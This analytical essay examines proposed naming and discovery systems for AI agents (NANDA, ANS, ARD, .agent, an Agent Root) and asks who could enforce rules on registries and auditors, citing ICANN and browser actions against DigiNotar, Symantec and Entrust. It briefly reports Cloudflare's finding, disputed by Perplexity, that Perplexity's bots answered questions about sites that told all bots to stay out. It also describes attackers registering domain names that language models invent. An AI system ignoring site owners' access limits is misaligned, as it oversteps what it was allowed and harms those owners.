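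The next version came out a day later, the day before the Vienna session. It kept only two types: a file that describes the agent or lists its owner's agents, and a gateway that the owner has authorised, so the index could no longer refer a client to another directory. Raskar and colleagues now describe DNS-based discovery as effective for organisations that can run it, and clients that already know such a route bypass their index. In Vienna, Raskar argued for a hybrid system because different parties may maintain an agent's identity, its description and the machine it runs on.

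Moon Bakery, the draft's main example, shows both the appeal of this and a weakness. Another company hosts the bakery's website, so the bakery has no practical way to publish agent records in the DNS. It relies instead on a registry entry backed by a proof file on the site.

But if the bakery can put a proof file on its website, it can probably also put a link to its agent card there, at the fixed address where other clients already look. Then it wouldn't need a registry. The draft also allows the bakery's registrar to vouch for it. That would make a better example, because the bakery wouldn't have to change its website.

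The case for an index is stronger for people like John, whose email provider controls example.net, so he can't publish anything there. His agent may run on a computer at home. Steven Mih, who builds such systems, told the Vienna session that many agents have no domain name and asked the group not to treat their owners as second-class citizens. Hobby projects and hackathon teams are in the same position.

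Even for them, the narrower design has a drawback. There can be several NANDA registries, but the draft gives them no way to pass queries to each other. If the bakery registers with one and a customer's agent queries another, the agent gets an empty list, as if the bakery had no agent. The DNS avoids this because every lookup starts from the same root. Under the 19 July version, a registry could have referred the client to another one. Now the customer has to configure the right registry in advance, or the bakery has to register with all of them.

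### What a readable name is worth to a machine

Domain names spare people from remembering numbers, but software can store a 64-character key fingerprint as easily as amazon.com. In *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues value domain names for being unique, stable, neutral and widely recognised, and for letting organisations build on trust they have already earned. A random identifier could also be unique, stable and neutral, but people wouldn't recognise it, and people still write payment rules, read logs and approve large transfers. A manager approving a $50,000 transfer can recognise supplier.example but not a fingerprint.

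Readable names also make lookalikes possible. A fraudster can register a name in which a Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin one, and most people won't see the difference. A program that compares the name with a stored copy will reject it. A language model that only judges whether a name looks right lacks that protection, and a plausible name like payments-supplier.example.com can fool it without any substituted letters.

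Raskar and colleagues want registries to detect lookalike names, withhold a name until the applicant proves a right to it, and avoid giving organisations' names to whoever applies first. These precautions are sensible, but they require a registry to judge who deserves a name, which first-come registration mostly avoids. The draft also forbids clients from relying on a display name alone when it matters who is behind an agent. ARD also keeps display names separate from identifiers, since anyone can call an agent "Corporate Assistant".

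Language models sometimes invent names. Coding assistants have recommended software packages that didn't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for downloads. A model that has to order from Moon Bakery might write moonbakery.example instead of moon-bakery.example. The lookup fails harmlessly if nobody owns that domain, but if a fraudster owns it, the lookup succeeds and the certificate is valid.

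People mistype names too, but their mistakes vary. Thousands of customers may use the same model, which may tend to make the same mistake for all of them. A fraudster could ask it for the bakery's address 1,000 times and register the most common wrong answers.

Random identifiers largely avoid this. If a trillion agents had 256-bit identifiers, the chance that a randomly invented identifier belonged to one of them would be about 10¹² / 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁶⁵. If each identifier is a hash of the agent's key, a fraudster also can't claim a particular wrong identifier, because they would have to find a key that hashes to it. But a person who pasted in the wrong identifier would probably never notice.

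A client can use both. ARD ties them together by requiring an agent's cryptographic identity to match the domain in its readable identifier. The customer's software should take the bakery's name from a contract, an old invoice or an address book, never from the model's memory. Once someone has checked a first order, the software can save the agent's key with the name. If the model later writes moonbakery.example, the software will find no saved key for that name and can hold the order until a person checks it.

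## Who can enforce rules on registries and certifiers

A saved key protects a customer who has already dealt with the bakery. On a first order, the customer's software has to rely on whoever runs the registry or signed the agent's audit. The registry might have listed a fraudster under the bakery's name, and the auditor might never have examined the agent. Rules against this have little effect unless someone can penalize the registries and auditors that break them.

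ICANN can enforce rules on the companies that list and sell domain names, and browser makers can enforce rules on certificate authorities (CAs). Their power comes from different sources, and an agent index could easily lack both.

### ICANN's shared root and its contracts

Nearly every resolver starts from the same root zone. Anyone can publish a rival root, but most people can't reach a name that exists only there. A company that wants to run an ending such as .shop therefore needs ICANN to add it to the shared root zone, and ICANN does so only under a contract. That contract requires the company to sell names through accredited registrars. The registrars' own contracts with ICANN require them to bind each customer to certain terms, so a rule can reach registrants who have no contract with ICANN.

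If a registrar breaks its contract, ICANN can end its accreditation and move its customers' names to another registrar. It can also replace a failing registry while the names keep working. In 2020, ICANN's board blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm by refusing its consent. The seller was the Internet Society, a nonprofit separate from ICANN, although Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, who joined the campaign against the sale, describes it as ICANN's own attempt to sell.

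Most bodies that run country-code endings have no comparable contract with ICANN, which leaves a large gap in the chain of contracts. One of those endings is .ai, which belongs to Anguilla and is popular with AI companies.

ICANN also can't use its contracts to govern what agents do. Since 2016, its bylaws have barred it from regulating services that use domain names, or the content they provide, except where its narrow technical mission requires it. The agent at support.example.com is such a service. This restraint is sensible because if ICANN could delete names for bad conduct, governments and companies would press it to delete their opponents' names. In March 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to disconnect Russia's domain endings from the root, and ICANN refused.

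Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required a registrar with actionable evidence of phishing, or another kind of DNS abuse on ICANN's list, to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. Registries have a similar duty. In July 2024, ICANN formally accused the registry for .top of failing to deal with phishing reports, and gave it about a month to fix the problem or risk losing its contract.

These rules would help against the look-alike payments-supplier.example.com, because posing as a supplier to collect money is phishing. They wouldn't help against a real supplier's agent that overcharges, and the GNSO's 2026 proposal on associated domains wouldn't change that.

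Williams (2026), in *AI Trust & Governance With DNS*, argues for extending the DNS to agents. Williams works at Infoblox, which sells DNS services. The paper's argument about who controls names is strong. Twelve organisations in several countries, including NASA, the Swedish company Netnod and Japan's WIDE Project, run the root servers, whereas a commercial agent registry might answer to one company and have opaque rules.

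Williams also counts an accepted universal takedown process, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), among the advantages. But the UDRP only settles trademark disputes, so a customer with a wrong invoice can't use it. A company can use it to win a domain name that someone registered in bad faith to exploit its brand, which usually takes a couple of months.

### Three certificate authorities that browsers dropped

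Browser makers have more direct power. If Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject a CA's certificates, no site owner will buy them. Browser makers have done this to several CAs.

In July 2011, an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, created more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for Google's sites. Someone then used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the browser makers, who learned of it in late August after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning in Chrome. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

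Symantec was one of the largest CAs. In January 2017, a researcher using public logs found certificates that Symantec had issued for names such as example.com without the owner's permission. Google's investigation found that Symantec had let four other companies issue certificates under its name without supervising them properly. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, while Symantec admitted to 127 bad ones. Chrome rejected Symantec's old certificates in two stages during 2018. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA.

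From November 2024, Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but accepted older ones until they expired. There had been no attack, but Google cited several years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Entrust had issued about 26,000 extended validation certificates without a required link to its policies, and then failed to revoke them on time.

### Why the browsers could do it

In each case, the browser makers had evidence that was hard to dispute. A certificate carries the CA's signature, so the CA can't deny issuing it. The owner of google.com knows whether it asked for a certificate, and anyone can see whether a certificate lacks a required field. Google and Symantec disagreed about the scale of the problem, but the 127 certificates were enough to show it existed.

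Luck played a part in catching DigiNotar, because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites used and so could detect a false certificate for Google but not for most other companies. Certificate transparency, which Google's engineers developed after that attack, gives every domain owner a way to detect false certificates. The CA submits each certificate to public logs and gets back signed timestamps. For certificates issued since the end of April 2018, Chrome opens a site normally only if the certificate has timestamps from at least two logs that Chrome recognises, run by different operators. A domain owner can watch the logs, or pay someone to do so, and learn of a false certificate soon after the CA issues it.

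A site owner can also switch to another CA in minutes and keep the same domain name, without visitors noticing. Even so, browser makers acted more slowly when many sites relied on a CA. They gave Symantec's customers more than a year to switch. After the DigiNotar attack, Microsoft delayed the update that blocked DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands, at the request of the Dutch government, whose sites depended on them.

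Without this threat, CAs would have little reason to be careful. The site owner pays the CA and wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, while visitors harmed by a false certificate pay it nothing. CAs also pay the auditors who are supposed to catch carelessness, and DigiNotar had passed its audits.

Suppose a CA's business is worth $100 million and the CA could save $2 million a year by skipping checks. If it considers only money, it will skip them unless the chance of removal by browsers is above 2% a year. Certificate transparency raises that chance, and removal would put the whole $100 million at risk because nearly all visitors rely on those browsers. Let's Encrypt charges nothing and is funded by donations and sponsorship, so it has less to gain from pleasing applicants, but browser makers hold it to the same rules.

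### Many registries and no common list

An auditor of agents has the same incentive problem as a certificate authority (CA), because the operator pays for the audit and the customers who rely on it pay nothing. Whether anyone could punish a careless auditor or registry depends on how the index works.

In NANDA's system of registries and trust zones, each zone chooses which certifiers to accept. If a hospital zone drops a bad certifier, that certifier can still sign claims for any zone that keeps it. No single zone can therefore shut a dishonest certifier out of the whole system, though this also protects honest certifiers from being excluded everywhere by one mistaken or politically motivated decision.

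ANS has a similar problem. Courtney and colleagues' design lets any organisation run a Registration Authority, a transparency log or a scoring service. Chrome's root program doesn't cover ANS's identity certificates. For now, the project's software installs the root certificate of one initial Registration Authority. Once there are several authorities, the software is supposed to fetch a bundle of all compliant authorities' root certificates from a "Federation Registry".

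That bundle would do for agents what Chrome's list of CAs does for websites. Whoever chooses its contents could exclude a Registration Authority, much as Google excluded Entrust. This may be the most powerful position in the design, but the draft doesn't say who would fill it or how an excluded authority could appeal.

Exclusion would also hurt a Registration Authority only if clients check what it vouches for. Bronze and Silver clients check the web certificate and the DNS, so they could keep dealing with an agent whose authority was no longer in the bundle. Only Gold clients and services that ask callers for an identity certificate would be affected. If most clients stop at Silver to save time, exclusion would change little for the authority's customers.

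Other parts of the design are closer to the web's. Switching Registration Authorities is easy because an ANS name contains the agent's own domain, not the authority's name. The log also lets a domain owner find registrations it never asked for. On the web, an owner can watch every certificate log that Chrome recognises because there are only a limited number. But if every organisation can run an ANS log, a false registration for support.example.com could be in a log that the domain's owner has never heard of.

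The same organisation may run both the Registration Authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues warn that if someone compromised it, nobody independent would check the entries. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash regularly on a public ledger that neither the authority nor the log operator controls. The operator then can't backdate or secretly remove an entry, but it can still add a new false entry with a valid proof. They also suggest letting an agent register with one organisation and use another's log. Chrome's rule goes further by requiring independent logs, and a Federation Registry could require them too.

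### Who could act like a browser maker

Many companies are interested in common standards for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), another Linux Foundation body, announced 97 new members in February. But joining a standards group doesn't oblige a company to refuse to deal with anyone. Three kinds of company could refuse, as Chrome does with bad certificates, and each already has some experience of doing so.

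**AI platforms.** When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps in late 2025, it required developers to verify their identity and submit each app for review. It could also require that an app's security audit come from an approved auditor, and developers who wanted to reach ChatGPT's users would have to comply. But OpenAI also sells its own agents, and an AI company might gain a lot by excluding a competitor, whereas a browser maker gains little by excluding an honest CA. Platforms also can't enforce rules on an agent that runs an open model on its owner's machine.

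Cloud and network companies can enforce rules on bots that reach websites through their networks. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, keeps a list of verified bots that its customers can let through. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from the list. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and told all bots to stay out, but Perplexity still answered questions about their content. Perplexity disputed the findings and said Cloudflare had attributed another service's traffic to it. The removal is probably the closest equivalent so far to a browser dropping a certificate authority. Cloudflare used a test that others could repeat, and its decision affected a large part of the web at once. But the decision concerned one company's crawlers, not a certifier, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells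 services for controlling bots.

Card companies already judge businesses by their conduct. Mastercard requires a bank that drops a shop for excessive disputes to add it to a list that other banks check before accepting a new shop. This applies, for example, when a shop's disputes in one month exceed 1% of its Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. The shop normally stays on the list for five years. Mastercard announced in 2025 that it would also register and verify AI agents before letting them pay through its Agent Pay programme, and Visa introduced a way for approved agents to sign their requests to shops.

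Payment networks look like the best enforcers where money is involved, because they see both sides of a transaction, learn about disputes, and can refuse the next payment. But they cover fewer cases than browsers do. An agent that leaks medical records may never cause a disputed payment, and a company usually pays a $50,000 invoice by bank transfer, which gives it weaker rights to dispute the payment than a card would.

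None of this amounts to a common rule that agents must appear in an index. The ANS adoption that the Linux Foundation reports is mostly tools that can check an ANS identity. The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service supports such checks, and a search tool called ANS Finder combines them with the ARD specification. Chrome's power came from refusing connections by default, whereas anyone can skip a check that a directory supports but doesn't require.

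### Proving that a certifier was wrong

Even a company with a browser maker's power would need grounds for using it, and errors in claims about behaviour are harder to prove than errors in certificates. Suppose an auditor signs the claim that support.example.com handles 99.9% of refunds correctly, and customers find 15 errors in the next 10,000 refunds instead of the expected ten. If the claim is true and errors are independent, there is about an 8% chance of at least 15 errors. Thirty errors would be too many to attribute to chance, but the auditor could reply that the agent's model had changed since the audit, and might well be right.

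A company that can see many audits has a better chance of detecting inaccurate ones. If the auditor made the same claim about 100 agents and each had 15 errors in 10,000 refunds, there would be 1,500 errors instead of the 1,000 implied by the claim. Chance would rarely shift that total by more than about 100. Model updates could still explain the difference, so an investigator should compare these agents with similar ones that other auditors had passed. Payment networks and scoring services could make that comparison, but a single customer couldn't.

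Entrust's removal suggests an easier route, which is to enforce procedural rules. Google only had to show that Entrust had broken such rules and hadn't corrected its failings, not that any certificate had helped a thief. An index could likewise require auditors to log every attestation publicly, keep the transcripts of their tests, state the number of trials, and report any mistake they discover within a fixed time. An auditor that claimed 3,000 trials but could produce only 30 transcripts would have broken a rule that anyone could check. These rules wouldn't stop a diligent auditor from being wrong about an agent, but they would make carelessness much riskier for auditors.

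### A governed ending for agents

ICANN can't regulate conduct, but a registry can set stricter rules for its own domain ending. For example, only US government bodies can hold .gov names. Dyson wants to use this freedom for .agent. The Agent Community Foundation, founded by Balázs Nemethi, would run the ending, and anyone who registered an agent there would accept requirements on transparency and liability. Dyson compares the registry to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes public companies publish audited accounts. Dyson discloses being an unpaid adviser to the foundation.

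Dyson's best idea is that every registrant should have liability insurance. An auditor gets its fee even if the agent later causes harm, but an insurer has to pay for the harm, so it has a reason to examine the agent first. Insurers also compete for customers and may misjudge a new kind of risk, but they lose their own money when they get it wrong.

The comparison with the SEC is weaker. A company generally has to register with the SEC before it can offer shares to the US public, and the SEC can demand documents and sue. An operator doesn't need a .agent name and can use .com if it dislikes the insurance requirement, and the registry's heaviest penalty is to take away a name. The rules would have force only if customers came to distrust consumer agents without a .agent name, as some people distrust a government website that doesn't end in .gov.

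Dyson expects large companies to rely on their own contracts anyway, and sees .agent as a service mainly for individuals and small businesses. Agent Community's *Why agents need names* adds that holders of other domain names could meet the same standard. That would extend the scheme's reach, but the foundation could enforce the standard on those holders only by withdrawing its approval, since it couldn't take away a .com name.

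ICANN's limits would also affect this plan, because its board decided in June 2024 not to accept commitments that restrict content into the contracts for new domain endings. ICANN would probably accept a rule that registrants must carry insurance, since it concerns who may hold a name, but it might reject a rule about what an agent may tell customers. The registry could still put such a rule in its own terms, but ICANN wouldn't enforce it if the registry stopped doing so.

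The foundation also has to win the .agent ending first. It applied on 12 August 2026, just before the deadline (Nemethi, 2026, *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*). Thirteen applicants want .agent, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. The foundation can't afford to win an auction, so it is relying on a process that gives priority to applicants who represent a genuine community. Only a handful qualified in the previous round, which opened in 2012. Dyson expects a decision in 2027. If another applicant wins, that applicant may prefer to sell as many names as possible.

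A registry that judges others will also face questions about its own decisions. The Agent Community runs public mailing lists on identity, security and trust, but people must request access to its governance list, which has no public archive. That is understandable in a young organisation, but would be much less so in one that resembled the SEC.

### An Agent Root

*DNS-like Agent Discovery Architecture* (Yao, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single root for agents, like the one that gives ICANN its leverage. Two of the draft's four authors work at CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain. A global "Agent Root" would keep a list of approved registries and send it to resolvers, which would collect agents' details from those registries and answer searches. If a registry turned malicious, the Agent Root would send every resolver an instruction to drop it.

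Much of this design is well suited to enforcement. The Agent Root would hold no data about individual agents, so whoever runs it would have few reasons to interfere with them, and one decision could exclude a registry everywhere. But the draft doesn't specify who would run the Agent Root, what counts as malicious, or how a registry could appeal, and its security section is still empty.

The naming scheme could also make the Agent Root reluctant to drop a registry. An agent called agent-hotel.example that joins a registry becomes agent-hotel.example.example-registry1.com. If the Agent Root drops that registry, the hotel's agent loses the name customers know it by. A website whose CA is dropped keeps its name, and ICANN can hand a failed registry's domain ending to another operator, but example-registry1.com belongs to the registry itself. The Agent Root might therefore be unwilling to drop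 a registry with ten million honest agents.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, built a prototype with engineers from Alibaba Cloud. It could handle more than 19,000 registrations a second, with an average delay of 58 milliseconds. This suggests that the software can cope with a heavy load, but getting rival companies and governments to accept one root is harder. China and the United States would each be wary of a root the other controlled. ICANN had a long head start because the shared DNS root was in general use before most governments cared about it. Zhang and colleagues leave fuller governance to future work.

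### ANS under the Linux Foundation

ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026. A technical steering committee now governs its seven-document specification, and separate teams maintain the code. *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several backers welcomed the move because no single company would control the standard. This is an improvement, because GoDaddy could previously have changed the specification alone.

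The committee decides what the documents say, but not who may run a Registration Authority. Courtney and colleagues want a body like the CA/Browser Forum to govern a market of authorities, but leave this to future work. They also plan a paper on fees, disputes and who looks after the root certificates.

The CA/Browser Forum is an incomplete model because only the browser makers can punish a certificate authority that breaks the Forum's rules. A forum of Registration Authorities without an equivalent of the browser makers could write rules but not enforce them. It would need members, such as payment companies or AI platforms, that were willing to reject a bad authority's registrations and didn't depend on that authority's fees.

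The Linux Foundation could impose a milder penalty by withdrawing the right to use the ANS name from an authority that broke the rules. It already lets companies call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if the product passes compatibility tests, and it could license the ANS name in the same way. Losing the name might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but a fraudulent authority could continue under another name.

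| Proposal | Who would set the rules | Heaviest penalty | How an operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's .agent | The registry, within ICANN's policies | Loss of the .agent name | Use another ending |
| Agent Root | Not stated | Removal of a whole registry from search | Use agents and resolvers outside the system |
| ANS | The steering committee, later a wider body | Removal of a Registration Authority from the trusted bundle | Deal with clients that check only the web certificate |

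In *ANS*, Bladel (2026) told a meeting of registries and registrars that the system is "subject to existing governance", and named ICANN, the IETF and the CA/Browser Forum. This is true of the parts ANS reuses, since ICANN's contracts cover many of the domain names and the Forum's rules cover the web certificates. But the IETF only writes standards, and the April draft was an independent submission that no IETF working group had adopted. None of the three oversees ANS's new parts, which are the Registration Authorities, the identity certificates and the logs.

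Ihsanullah's *DNSid* (2026) also cites the DNS's established institutions as a reason to build on it. The argument is stronger for DNSid because it adds no new class of authority that someone would have to supervise, though someone still has to run its logs honestly.

### Who profits from the names

Bladel works for GoDaddy, and his presentation compares a forecast of more than a billion agents by 2030 with about 350 million registered domain names. The comparison appeals to an audience that sells domain names because, if one agent in ten had its own domain at $10 a year, the industry would take in another $1 billion annually. The gain could be much smaller, since a company can put a thousand agents on free subdomains of a name it already owns. Domain Name Wire's *Birth certificates for AI agents* (2026) also presents agent identity as a way for the domain business to grow.

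At least five of the eleven organisations behind ANS sell domain names, certificates or DNS services: GoDaddy, Radix, DigiCert, Infoblox and Cloudflare. They know more than almost anyone about running such systems, and DigiCert took over Symantec's customers after Google lost confidence in Symantec. But these companies have more reason to increase registrations than to refuse any.

GoDaddy's commercial interests could weaken its enforcement. It helped to write ANS, sells the domain names that agents need, and runs a registry that gives agents a badge. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* quotes GoDaddy's claim that the badge helps users tell "vetted agents from potentially malicious ones". But a fraudster with a look-alike domain can register under ANS, and so could qualify for the badge. Stricter requirements would give users more reason to trust the badge,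 but some of GoDaddy's paying customers would go without one or switch to a competitor.
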